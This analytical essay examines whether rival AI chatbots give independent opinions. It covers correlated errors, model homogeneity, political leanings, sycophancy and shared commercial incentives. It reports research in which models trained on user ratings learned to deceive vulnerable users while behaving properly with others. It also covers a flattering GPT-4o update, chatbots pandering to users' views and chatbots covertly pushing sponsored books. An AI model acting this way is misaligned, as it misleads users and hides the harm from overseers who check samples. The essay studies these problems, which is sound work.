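If the errors are unrelated, the variance falls to σ²/n, and enough assistants will bring the average as close to the truth as she likes. If the correlation is, say, 0.6, five assistants give a variance of σ²(0.6 + 0.4/5) = 0.68σ². A single assistant gives σ², so the five are equivalent to 1/0.68, or about 1.5, independent ones. Adding more assistants shrinks the second term but leaves the 0.6, so no number of them is equivalent to more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If one assistant is typically out by £100, the average of five independent ones would be out by about £45, and the average of five correlated ones by about £82.

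All this assumes that the errors average out to zero over many questions. If every assistant also understates the cost of taxes by £50, the average of their answers will be £50 too low, however many assistants there are. Statisticians call this a bias. A voter with only one question can't distinguish it from a correlated error, since either way the assistants are wrong together.

The formula also covers a public in which each person consults one assistant. Suppose ten assistants share the market equally and each has a slant that typically moves its users by 5 points in one direction or the other. If the slants are independent, they mostly offset one another, and average opinion typically moves by 5/√10 ≈ 1.6 points. If they are correlated at 0.6, it typically moves by 5 × √0.64 = 4 points. In the correlated case, the public would get little of the protection that the sceptics expect from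 persuaders pushing in different directions, their second premise, even though no single company controlled what it heard.

### Agreement that looks like confirmation

The shopper who thought there was a 10% chance that a toothpaste repaired enamel became 50% sure when an honest dentist told her that it did. Suppose three AI assistants, each as reliable as the dentist, tell her this instead. If their errors are unrelated, each answer multiplies her odds by nine, taking them from 1:9 to 81:1, and she should be 99% sure.

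But suppose that 60% of the time all three assistants repeat one shared answer, and the rest of the time each works out its own. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.6, and their agreement multiplies her odds not by 729 but by

(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9³) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1³) = 13.8

She should be only about 60% sure.

Ordinary vigilance leads her towards the higher figure, because people tend to treat witnesses who share a source as if they were independent. In a village, she may know that both of her neighbours heard a rumour from Lisa, but she can't tell from the names and owners of two rival chatbots whether they share a source.

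Shared answers also make mistakes harder to catch. When the first assistant is wrong, an independent second one would contradict it 90% of the time. With the shared answers in this example, the second contradicts it only 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9). In the other 64% of these cases, even a careful shopper can come away more confident in the wrong answer.

### How alike the answers are

Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the University of Washington and elsewhere call the similarity between AI models an "Artificial Hivemind". They asked 25 language models to "write a metaphor about time" 50 times each. According to The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity*, the responses fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When asked to describe iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "sleek, without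 compromising". The two models' responses were 81% similar on average.

Similarity between long texts is hard to measure, so Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked for single words. He put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than 20 developers, eight times each. Asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses, so two answers drawn at random would match at least 64% of the time. Models that did not give the most common answer mostly gave the same runner-up. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare them.

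Models may also be growing more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used software that turns each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between responses from different companies' models. One task explicitly rewarded originality by asking for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a shoe, yet the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 requests from real users, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

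Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, object that a single score of this kind hides too much. They applied 25 measures to 18 models and scaled each measure so that 1 means answers from two different models are as close as two answers from the same model, and 0 means they are no closer than randomly paired answers. Overall meaning scored 0.91, and a sentence-by-sentence comparison of content scored 0.81. Shared wording scored only 0.34 or 0.51, depending on the measure, and the ways models open and close their answers scored about 0.1.

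Qiu and colleagues found that different companies' models had drifted apart on most of the measures that changed significantly between 2024 and 2026. The models became more alike in overall meaning, however, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Qiu and colleagues write that the models "say similar things in different words". Someone checking one chatbot against another might therefore be influenced by the shared content without seeing the repeated wording that would have shown her the two answers weren't independent.

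### From shared answers to shared errors

The ρ in the formula is a correlation between errors, which none of these scores measures. Two assistants can agree without sharing an error, as they do when both name Paris as the capital of France, and "Serendipity" is not a mistake either.

A direct measurement would use questions that both models get wrong. If each question has four options, two models that err independently should pick the same wrong option on about a third of these questions, provided the wrong options are equally plausible. If they match much more often, either the models share a fault or one wrong option is especially plausible. In either case, a user who asked both assistants would get the same false answer.

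Some existing results at least put an upper limit on how many errors the models share. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test on the midterms, GPT-5.5 scored 89% in English and Muse Spark 61%. If both faced the same questions, Muse Spark failed 39 in every 100, and GPT-5.5 must have succeeded on at least 28 of those. A Muse Spark user would therefore have gained a lot by also asking GPT-5.5, but a GPT-5.5 user might have gained nothing by asking Muse Spark, which could have failed every question that GPT-5.5 did.

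Models also differ in whether they will mislead people on request. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue a false case, so a person who heard one from Claude, Gemini or Grok could have got a different answer by asking GPT-5.2.

### Why rival models converge

Jiang and colleagues suspect three causes: overlapping training data, AI-written text that has leaked into that data, and similar methods of shaping the models' behaviour. They say these explanations still need to be tested.

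Any of these could spread errors as well as metaphors. AI companies collect much of their training text from the same public internet, so a mistake that is common online can reach all their chatbots through training, and again when the chatbots search the web. A campaign that fills websites with material for chatbots to cite, as a Texas firm proposed in 2026, doesn't need a separate plan for each company.

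Models also learn from one another. In distillation, a company trains a small model on a larger one's answers, and the small model may pick up the larger one's mistakes along with its skills. This can also happen by accident, since the web now contains a lot of AI-written text. Patel and colleagues could not rule out such hidden links between the model families they compared.

The clearest evidence concerns post-training. Parikh followed three sets of open models through that stage and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, moved their answers furthest towards those of other models. The major companies' heavily post-trained assistants gave the answers most similar to other models', while lightly post-trained models were among the least similar. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) similarly found that newer models trained to follow instructions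 write less varied English than older models or human journalists.

Qiu and colleagues found that models acquire their distinctive presentation styles during fine-tuning as well. Fine-tuning thus seems to make the content of models' answers more alike while giving each model its own style of presentation.

AI systems won't inevitably converge on the same answers. Once Parikh accounted for differences between large and small versions of each model, he found no general trend towards conformity across successive releases. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conformist, but Claude reversed that trend in its fifth generation. Other companies have little commercial reason to make their models less conformist, because a customer who uses only one assistant never notices that the others would have told her the same thing.

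### Which way the models lean

Models that all compare time to a river may still push voters in different directions, so their politics has to be studied separately. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took 1,019 real political conversations between people and ChatGPT and put the users' questions to five other companies' models. Three AI judges classified every answer, including ChatGPT's original one. The table covers the 883 questions on which all three judges gave valid verdicts, and uses the majority verdict for each answer.

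| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's original answers (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | 18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 23.5 |

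All six models lean liberal. Someone who divided her questions equally among them would still get 13.7 percentage points more liberal answers than conservative ones, and no mix of the six would eliminate the gap. But most answers from every model were neutral, and Mistral's lean was nearly four times ChatGPT's.

The judges are a weak point because they were AI models with leanings of their own. If they share an idea of what counts as neutral, a majority vote among three of them is much weaker evidence than three independent opinions. They were also unanimous on only about half to two thirds of the answers.

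Human judges have reached a similar conclusion. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of answers from eight companies' models. On 18 of 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats in seven. The Washington Post ran its own test in June 2026, and ChatGPT had the strongest left-wing lean, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok* (2026). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds that even "anti-woke" models leaned left.

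Such tests depend heavily on what the tester counts as neutral. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a critique of the Post's method, points out that a model could mention both sides' arguments every time and still pick the left-wing policy whenever someone made it choose. Other researchers give chatbots political quizzes designed for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which reports one such test, acknowledges that quizzes oversimplify political views and can't capture how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation.

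"Left" and "right" are less useful labels in countries with many parties. In Denmark, popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask how to vote, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Two chatbots that both lean left could still recommend different parties there, and so offset each other in an election.

### Where the models part company

Grok's overall lean is close to ChatGPT's, but Grok took a side more often, in about a third of its answers compared with a fifth of ChatGPT's. It was the only model to lean conservative on war and the military. It also leaned conservative on surveillance, but it was at least as liberal as the others on criminal justice. A user who asked both Grok and Claude about military spending would have a reasonable chance of getting two different views.

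In an earlier set of tests, Aldahoul and colleagues asked 31 models to answer survey questions as if they were American voters. Mistral Nemo took conservative positions on gun control, DeepSeek on government spending and Grok on climate, even though the models as a group were well to the left of the average voter. Agreement between models therefore varies by subject, and rivals may offset one another on gun control while all leaning the same way on economic inequality.

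The models' political leanings also change with the wording of a question and with time, so a measurement of how alike the models are can go out of date within one campaign. In the latest version of the paper, models that answered opinion surveys fairly consistently were scattered between the two parties when they had to vote on real bills and court cases. Researchers at MIT put more than 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 American campaign. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the models were "sensitive to steering" and that the traits they associated with each candidate shifted over the months.

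### Does a leaning persuade anyone by itself?

A shared lean matters for democratic feedback only if it changes what users think. The first version of the paper by Aldahoul and colleagues suggested it does. In early 2025, they asked 1,500 Americans whether they supported four policies. Before answering some of the questions, chosen at random, participants spent at least three minutes with a chatbot that the researchers had classed as extreme on that subject. Two thirds of the participants' messages only asked for information. Participants were still 5 percentage points more likely to agree with the chatbot's position on questions where they had used it.

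The latest version reports a new experiment with a very different result. The researchers preregistered it, meaning they fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. It involved 1,523 people and covered gun control, immigration, the police and taxes. On each subject, the researchers picked models that leaned conservative and models that leaned liberal. They told some to argue for a side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Another chatbot was instructed to present both sides, and a control group had no conversation.

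Models that behaved naturally had no detectable influence. The estimate was 0.2 points away from the model's side, and, roughly converted, the data are consistent with an effect of one or two points at most. The researchers stopped recruiting early because more participants had almost no chance of changing this result. Instructing models to argue for a side added 10.6 points. Overall, talking to a model moved people 3.5 points towards its side, but this figure averages the two kinds of conversation and so doesn't show the effect of either.

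Several differences between the experiments could explain why the 5 points disappeared. The first compared people who had spent several minutes on a question with people who had answered in about 16 seconds, so extra thought might have caused some of the change. It can't explain all of it, because the chatbot that presented both sides in the second experiment had no detectable effect. The second experiment also used models that leaned in opposite directions on the same subject, which better tests whether people follow the model's own position. Its models were also newer, and their leanings may show less in ordinary answers.

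Steered models persuaded people less when they argued against a person's own party. The researchers had predicted no such difference and want to see the result replicated, but a theory of vigilance would predict it.

The new experiment measured attitudes on familiar subjects immediately after a single three-minute conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that people return to the same assistant repeatedly, so an effect too small to detect might still build up, though nobody has yet shown that it does. The table of leanings now looks less alarming, because a lean shared by six models does no harm if none of them changes anyone's views. A shared lean would do harm if several companies steered their models in the same direction at once, because steering clearly works and no rival would be arguing the other way.

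### Rivals that each agree with the user

A chatbot that adapts to its user may have no fixed slant to compare with a rival's. *AI Pandering* describes a test in which other AI systems posed as users with various political outlooks and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but both chatbots inferred it and adjusted how far they agreed, how confident they sounded about factual claims and which news sources they recommended. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view.

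A chatbot that agrees with everybody pushes the public in no particular direction, which seems to support the sceptics. It also defeats the purpose of a second opinion. A user who distrusts vaccines may have her suspicion confirmed by ChatGPT and then by Grok, while her neighbour, who trusts vaccines, is told twice that they are safe. Both have consulted two companies' chatbots and learned mostly what they already thought. In the terms of the formula, the assistants' errors are highly correlated for any one user even if they cancel out across all users.

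Someone who measured only average opinion would miss this problem. It may also be hard to compete away, because customers tend to like agreement.

### The case that agreement is a good sign

Models might give similar answers because they draw the right conclusion from the same evidence. Accurate thermometers in the same room also agree, and their agreement is no reason to worry about whether they are independent.

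The philosopher Dan Williams makes a version of this case in a 2026 essay for his newsletter, Conspicuous Cognition. He argues that social media gave influence to ordinary people's beliefs and biases at the expense of experts, and that chatbots do the reverse. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes with approval the passage where Williams calls chatbots "a technocratising force". Williams builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews' idea that language models bring people's pictures of reality closer together. Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage* sums up the hope as a gradual return to evidence and expertise without censorship.

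If Williams is right, some of what the tests record as left-wing bias may be accuracy. The Decoder also notes that some of the right-leaning positions in the Washington Post's test conflict with scientific consensus. A chatbot that gave equal time to claims that vaccines are safe and claims that they are dangerous would look more balanced but leave its users worse informed. Where the apparent bias is accuracy, people would be converging on the truth, and elections would correct governments better than before because more voters would know what their government had done.

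When someone asks for a word, rival models converge on "serendipity", though no fact about the world makes it the right answer. They can therefore agree for reasons unrelated to evidence. This doesn't show that they do so on vaccines or taxes, but their agreement proves little until someone has checked where it comes from.

According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, Williams accepts that experts can be wrong and that people's views may become less varied. The title refers to the journalist Walter Lippmann's proposal, a century ago, for expert bureaus that would assemble facts and explain them to the public. Assistants that all defer to the same experts will share those experts' mistakes. If experts are right on 95 questions out of 100, a public that follows them will do better on average than one that argues everything out for itself, but it may have nobody left to point out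 the mistakes on the other five.

Experts can help less with preferences than with facts. An economist can tell a voter how much money a tax would raise and who would pay it, but not how much to care about lower taxes compared with shorter hospital queues. When assistants agree on such a question, shared evidence can't fully explain why.

### Telling shared accuracy from shared bias

Users can't tell from how a conversation feels whether an AI's claims are true. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated the AI that argued for a conspiracy theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and afterwards they reported more trust in AI.

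A better method is to collect questions whose answers later become known, such as how much revenue a new tax raised, and look at those on which the models agreed. The table shows how often five models that each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right would all agree, and how often they would be right when they did.

| Correlation between errors | All five agree | Right when all five agree |
|---|---|---|
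| 0 | 33% | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 84% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

If the models' errors are independent, unanimity is close to proof. At a correlation of 0.6, where all five models share a single answer 60% of the time, unanimity adds only four points to the confidence that one model's answer would justify. A researcher could test today's assistants on a few hundred questions with settled answers, see which row of the table they resemble, and publish a figure that users could apply when two chatbots agree.

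For the many political questions that never get a settled answer, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* suggests asking whether a model follows evidence and logic equally well in both directions. A tester could describe a careful study which found that a higher minimum wage reduced employment, then describe the same study with the opposite result. A model that follows evidence should change its conclusion by about as much in each case. If every company's model readily accepts the same result and finds fault with the other, the models share a bias, even if each can cite real sources for its doubts.

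Another test uses subjects on which specialists disagree with the left. Most economists are sceptical of rent control, for example, and nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal. If models lean left only because experts do, they should not take left-wing positions on these subjects. If they still do, their lean on these subjects has some other source.

Researchers can also check when in training the models begin to agree. If they already agree before fine-tuning, the cause could be evidence in their training text or errors that are common in it. If they first agree during fine-tuning, where Parikh found the largest step towards the common answer, the agreement more likely reflects what companies and their raters consider a good answer.

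## What if all rivals gain from the same influence?

Rival chatbots can push people in the same direction because they were trained on much the same text. They can also do so because their makers all profit from the same change in their customers, and in that case more competition may not help. For example, two soft-drink companies compete over which cola people buy, but both want people to drink more cola.

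Imagine a town where 400 people drink cola, half of them one brand and half the other. Each company runs a campaign that wins 20 drinkers from its rival and persuades 5 people who drink water to take up cola. The 20s cancel out but the 5s add up, so each brand ends with 205 customers and the town has 410 cola drinkers. More generally, suppose the first company runs a campaigns and the second runs b, and each campaign wins d customers from the rival and m people who drank no cola before. Then

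First company's lead over the second = (2d + m)(a − b)

Increase in cola drinkers = m(a + b)

A rival's campaigns reduce the first figure and increase the second. Neither company will expose what the other leaves out about sugar, because neither gains if people go back to water.

Competition does weaken a company's incentive to promote cola in general. If the 5 new drinkers choose between the two brands at random, the company that recruited them gets only half, and with ten brands it would get a tenth. A monopolist would get them all. Milk producers have much the same problem, and have paid for joint campaigns to get people to drink milk.

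### Galbraith, Hayek and where wants come from

Economists argued about this long before AI. In "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacked the idea that rich societies need ever more production because people want ever more goods. He argued that if producing the goods also creates the wants, the wants can't justify the production. He compared anyone who thinks otherwise to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel itself is turning. He said production creates wants partly through advertising and partly through imitation, because people want what their neighbours have. He accepted that some wants, such as a hungry man's desire for food, arise without either.

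The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961) that people learn almost all their wants from others. Nobody would want to read Jane Austen if novels didn't exist, but that doesn't make literature unimportant. He added that no producer can determine what people want, because the result of its efforts depends on what all the others do, and customers can still choose among their offers.

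Hayek's point about literature is a good answer to Galbraith's claim that learned wants are not urgent. It does less to show that customers can correct producers, because that depends on who taught them the want. Readers mostly pick up a taste for Austen from teachers and friends, who make no money from the books. If a publisher could create that taste more cheaply than it could find good novels, its sales would no longer show that it was serving readers well.

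Hayek's point about producers holds for brands. But he also wrote that producers' "joint but uncoordinated efforts" are merely one part of the environment that shapes wants, and the cola companies can increase the total number of cola drinkers without coordinating. Whether the joint effect is small is a question of fact, and Hayek offered no figures.

Hayek considered a consumer who hears from only one producer, and argued that the "much more powerful example of his fellows" would soon offset the harm. This is plausible if her neighbours have heard from different producers or from none. But if advertisers have pushed them all towards cola, their example adds to the pressure on her through the imitation Galbraith described. Hayek's reply therefore doesn't settle what happens when all producers push the same way.

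### Did cigarette advertising sell brands or smoking?

Tobacco companies have long said that they advertise to win smokers from one another. In a 2012 submission quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, Philip Morris told the British government that brands and packaging "have nothing to do with why young people begin smoking". Hugh High's *Does Advertising Increase Smoking?*, a late-1990s survey for a free-market think tank, likewise concluded that advertising affects brands' market shares but found no evidence that it increases total consumption.

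Kenkel, Mathios and Wang (2015), in *Menthol Cigarette Advertising and Cigarette Demand*, report that public health researchers mostly find that advertising encourages young people to start smoking, while economists who compare advertising budgets with sales find little effect on total sales. One analysis of 137 such estimates implied that 10% more advertising raises demand by less than 1%.

Their own study shows why the fields disagree. They matched Americans' magazine-reading habits with the cigarette advertisements in those magazines. Smokers exposed to the most menthol advertisements were about 30 percentage points more likely to smoke menthols, but the link mostly disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences such as race and age, because companies had advertised in magazines whose readers already preferred menthols. They found no effect on whether people smoked, how much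 they smoked or whether they tried to quit. However, they also found no effect on the choice of menthol over ordinary cigarettes, which is close to what the industry says advertising is for. Magazine advertising was at a historically low level for most of the period, so the study may be weak evidence about the effects of cigarette advertising at its height.

Teenagers seem to respond more to cigarette advertising than adults do. The Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health, an American government panel, reported that 86% of teenage smokers used the three most heavily advertised brands, compared with 30% of adults. This suggests that advertising influences which brand young smokers pick, though the same teenagers might have smoked other brands without it.

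A ban is a better test of the joint effect than studies of advertising budgets, because it can stop every company's advertising at once, whereas those studies measure the effect of adding a little more when there is already a lot. In January 2025 BMJ Group publicised an analysis that pooled 16 studies with about half a million participants. Bans were associated with 20% lower odds of smoking, which in a country where 20% of people smoke would mean a fall to about 17%. They were also associated with a 37% lower risk of taking up smoking, but not with quitting. We would expect this if advertising recruits new smokers, although only three of the studies looked at quitting. Most of the 16 studies were observational, and a government that bans advertising may well be doing other things to discourage smoking.

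By contrast, a 2010 review, *What is Learned from Longitudinal Studies of Advertising and Youth Drinking*, concluded that neither partial nor complete advertising bans reduce smoking. *The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation* describes two international comparisons that found complete bans do reduce smoking. The two comparisons disagreed about partial bans, which leave companies free to advertise elsewhere.

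Cigarette advertising probably increased smoking, mainly by recruiting young people, as well as moving smokers between brands, but nobody has measured the effect precisely. Even a small effect on starting would matter, because a teenager who starts may buy cigarettes for decades. These studies mostly measured what people smoked, not what they wanted. Kenkel and colleagues did measure an attitude, and found that menthol advertising made no difference to whether teenagers agreed that "people who smoke are stupid".

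Smoking fell from 43% of American adults in 1965 to 20% in 2011, even though cigarette companies kept advertising. Opposition came from outside the industry, including doctors, governments and campaigners. Between 1967 and 1970, American broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements also had to give free time to messages against smoking, and cigarette consumption per adult fell. When Congress banned cigarette advertising from television and radio, most of the free messages ended too, and consumption rose slightly for the next three years. Other things changed in those years, but the episode suggests that an opponent with a different message can do more to counter cigarette advertising than a rival cigarette company can.

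Sometimes the opponent is another industry. Tuchman (2015) found that e-cigarette advertising reduced demand for traditional cigarettes, and predicted that banning it would increase cigarette sales by about 3%. But e-cigarette companies mostly sell nicotine too, so they have no reason to persuade people to give it up.

### What AI companies would all gain from

AI companies compete for customers, but they can all gain if people spend more time with AI, rely on it for more decisions and buy more of what it recommends. Cola companies have some reason to let a rival recruit new cola drinkers, who may switch brands the next week. AI companies have less reason to wait, because a person who gets used to asking an assistant about everything usually asks the one that already has her files and past conversations. The company that encouraged the habit therefore keeps most of the benefit.

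A company can do this unintentionally by training its models on what users approve of. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive vulnerable users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a company that checked a small sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what such training rewards but doesn't measure changes in what real people want.

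A milder case involved a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. Public complaints led OpenAI to correct the mistake quickly, which supports the sceptics. But the flattery was blatant, and the flattering version had scored well on the company's usual measures of customer approval.

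A system that recommends videos or posts can hold a viewer's attention by finding what she likes, or by changing what she likes to something easier to supply. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argued that a system trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to change users' preferences, and studied this in simulations. They also showed that designers could use past data to predict such shifts and penalise a system for causing them, while still keeping users engaged. This is one of the few studies in which preferences themselves change, rather than beliefs or choices. But the researchers had to assume that the simulated users' preferences could be changed, so the result doesn't show how easily real people's can.

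In a large experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Over three months around the 2020 American election, these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. This is reassuring about politics but less so about shared incentives, because the algorithm had increased the time people chose to spend, which every platform gains from. The experiment did not establish whether people wanted the extra time or merely found it hard to stop.

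### Do people prefer chatbots that flatter them?

Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user "sycophancy". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 Americans discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those whose behaviour it endorsed were about 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

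The researchers conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. But they used a disapproving chatbot as the comparison, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot. They gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to give away, and asked which way they were leaning. An ordinary chatbot then gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. People with opposite leanings who used the chatbot made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push such people further apart. The chatbot had supplied useful information, and people seem to have allowed for its flattery, as a theory of vigilance would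 predict.

When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot even more flattering, opposite groups no longer moved as close together, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also compared 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater flattery. This is good evidence against a race in which every company has to flatter users more than its rivals do.

But a company whose AI flatters less may also lose customers. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested versions of one OpenAI model that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept disputing answers to factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first scored 82%, the ordinary version 60% and the most flattering version 9%. About 400 people then used these versions to discuss policy or improve emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first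 version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one.

Together, these results suggest that companies already offer roughly as much flattery as customers like. Competition would then discourage companies from offering either more or less. Every company could settle at a similar level, and customers who say they value truthfulness would have little chance to try a more truthful assistant.

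The harm from that level seems to depend on the task. On questions with right answers, Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found the opposite when 557 people tried to work out the hidden rule behind a sequence of numbers. An ordinary chatbot lowered people's chances of discovering the rule and raised their confidence in their guesses about as much as an openly flattering one did. People who received unbiased examples discovered the rule five times as often. A chatbot that agrees too readily may still help people who lack a fact, but it does little to help them discover that their own ideas are wrong.

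Most of these experiments measured choices, opinions or ratings of the chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closer to measuring a preference by asking people how inclined they were to seek personal advice from AI compared with close friends and family. For three weeks, participants discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group had no chatbot. People still favoured friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. Those with the flattering chatbot were also a little less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they spent no less time with other people.

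So a stated preference moved slightly in a direction that benefits every AI company. This may be because people came to believe the chatbot gave helpful advice, while their basic wants stayed the same. Three weeks is also too short to show whether the shift would last or grow.

In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the one that flattered them. If three companies each sold one kind, the flattering company would have more than half the market, and the other two would be tempted to copy it. If both did, each company would have about a third of the market, and customers could buy only flattering chatbots. But 45% of people chose one of the other two kinds, so a company that kept its neutral or challenging chatbot might do well by serving the customers its rivals had abandoned.

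### A chatbot that sells books

Advertising within chatbots gives companies another shared interest. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they identified the promotion. The second score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

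| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

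People chose sponsored books nearly three times as often when a chatbot tried to persuade them as when they used search. The warning and labels reduced this only slightly, and the drop could be due to chance. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but their success was most closely linked to raising doubts about the alternatives and describing them flatly.

The experiment also tested whether chatbots made people more likely to buy a book at all. After choosing, people could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups, although the researchers had predicted that chatbots would increase sales. The chatbots changed which book people chose without making them keener to have one. Tobacco companies claim that cigarette advertising works the same way, by shifting smokers between brands without increasing smoking.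 But the chatbots were instructed to promote particular books, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a shop told its chatbot to make people want more books.

Salvi and colleagues take the steady rate of keeping books as a sign of genuine conviction, because people talked into a book they didn't want would have taken the dollar instead. Another possible explanation is that most people didn't much care which book they got. Roughly two thirds preferred a dollar, even though the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Either way, the experiment measured people's choices and how much they valued them at the time, not any lasting change in taste. When people learned which books the shop had been promoting, about five percentage points fewer of those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept theirs.

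If every publisher paid for promotion, their efforts would largely cancel out, since a chatbot can't favour every book over every other. The chatbot's owner would still collect money from all of them. Rival owners would all gain if customers were used to taking a chatbot's advice about what to buy.

### Leaving, selling trust and copying the happy

Sceptics can reply that customers will leave a product that harms them, and some do. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which examined what ChatGPT users said about its flattery, found that some stopped chatting with it and used it only for practical tasks. Many of them blamed the company's wish to keep people engaged.

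They had noticed the flattery, though. Without labels, fewer than a quarter of the people who used Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. Customers must also still want to avoid the harm. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song found that smartphone users cut their use of social media when they could set limits for themselves, and estimated that poor self-control accounted for 31% of that use. Those people wanted to use social media less, so a company could win them over by helping them cut back, but that offer would not appeal to someone who had come to want the extra hours.

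She also needs a better assistant to switch to. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American students who used TikTok would want an average of $59 to give it up for four weeks while their classmates stayed on it. But they would pay $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, leave. Leaving a chatbot should be easier, because a person's friends don't have to leave with her. But switching won't help if every rival flatters its users equally.

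A company could provide the alternative by selling trustworthiness. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot Claude free of advertisements, soon after OpenAI had said it would test them in ChatGPT. Cigarette companies competed in a similar way when evidence of the harm from smoking emerged in the 1950s. According to Kenkel and colleagues, brands fought a "Tar Derby" over which had the least tar and nicotine. So rivals will sometimes compete to reduce a harm they all cause, once customers worry about it. But smokers couldn't check for themselves which cigarettes were safer, and in 2009 American law banned descriptions such as "light" as misleading.

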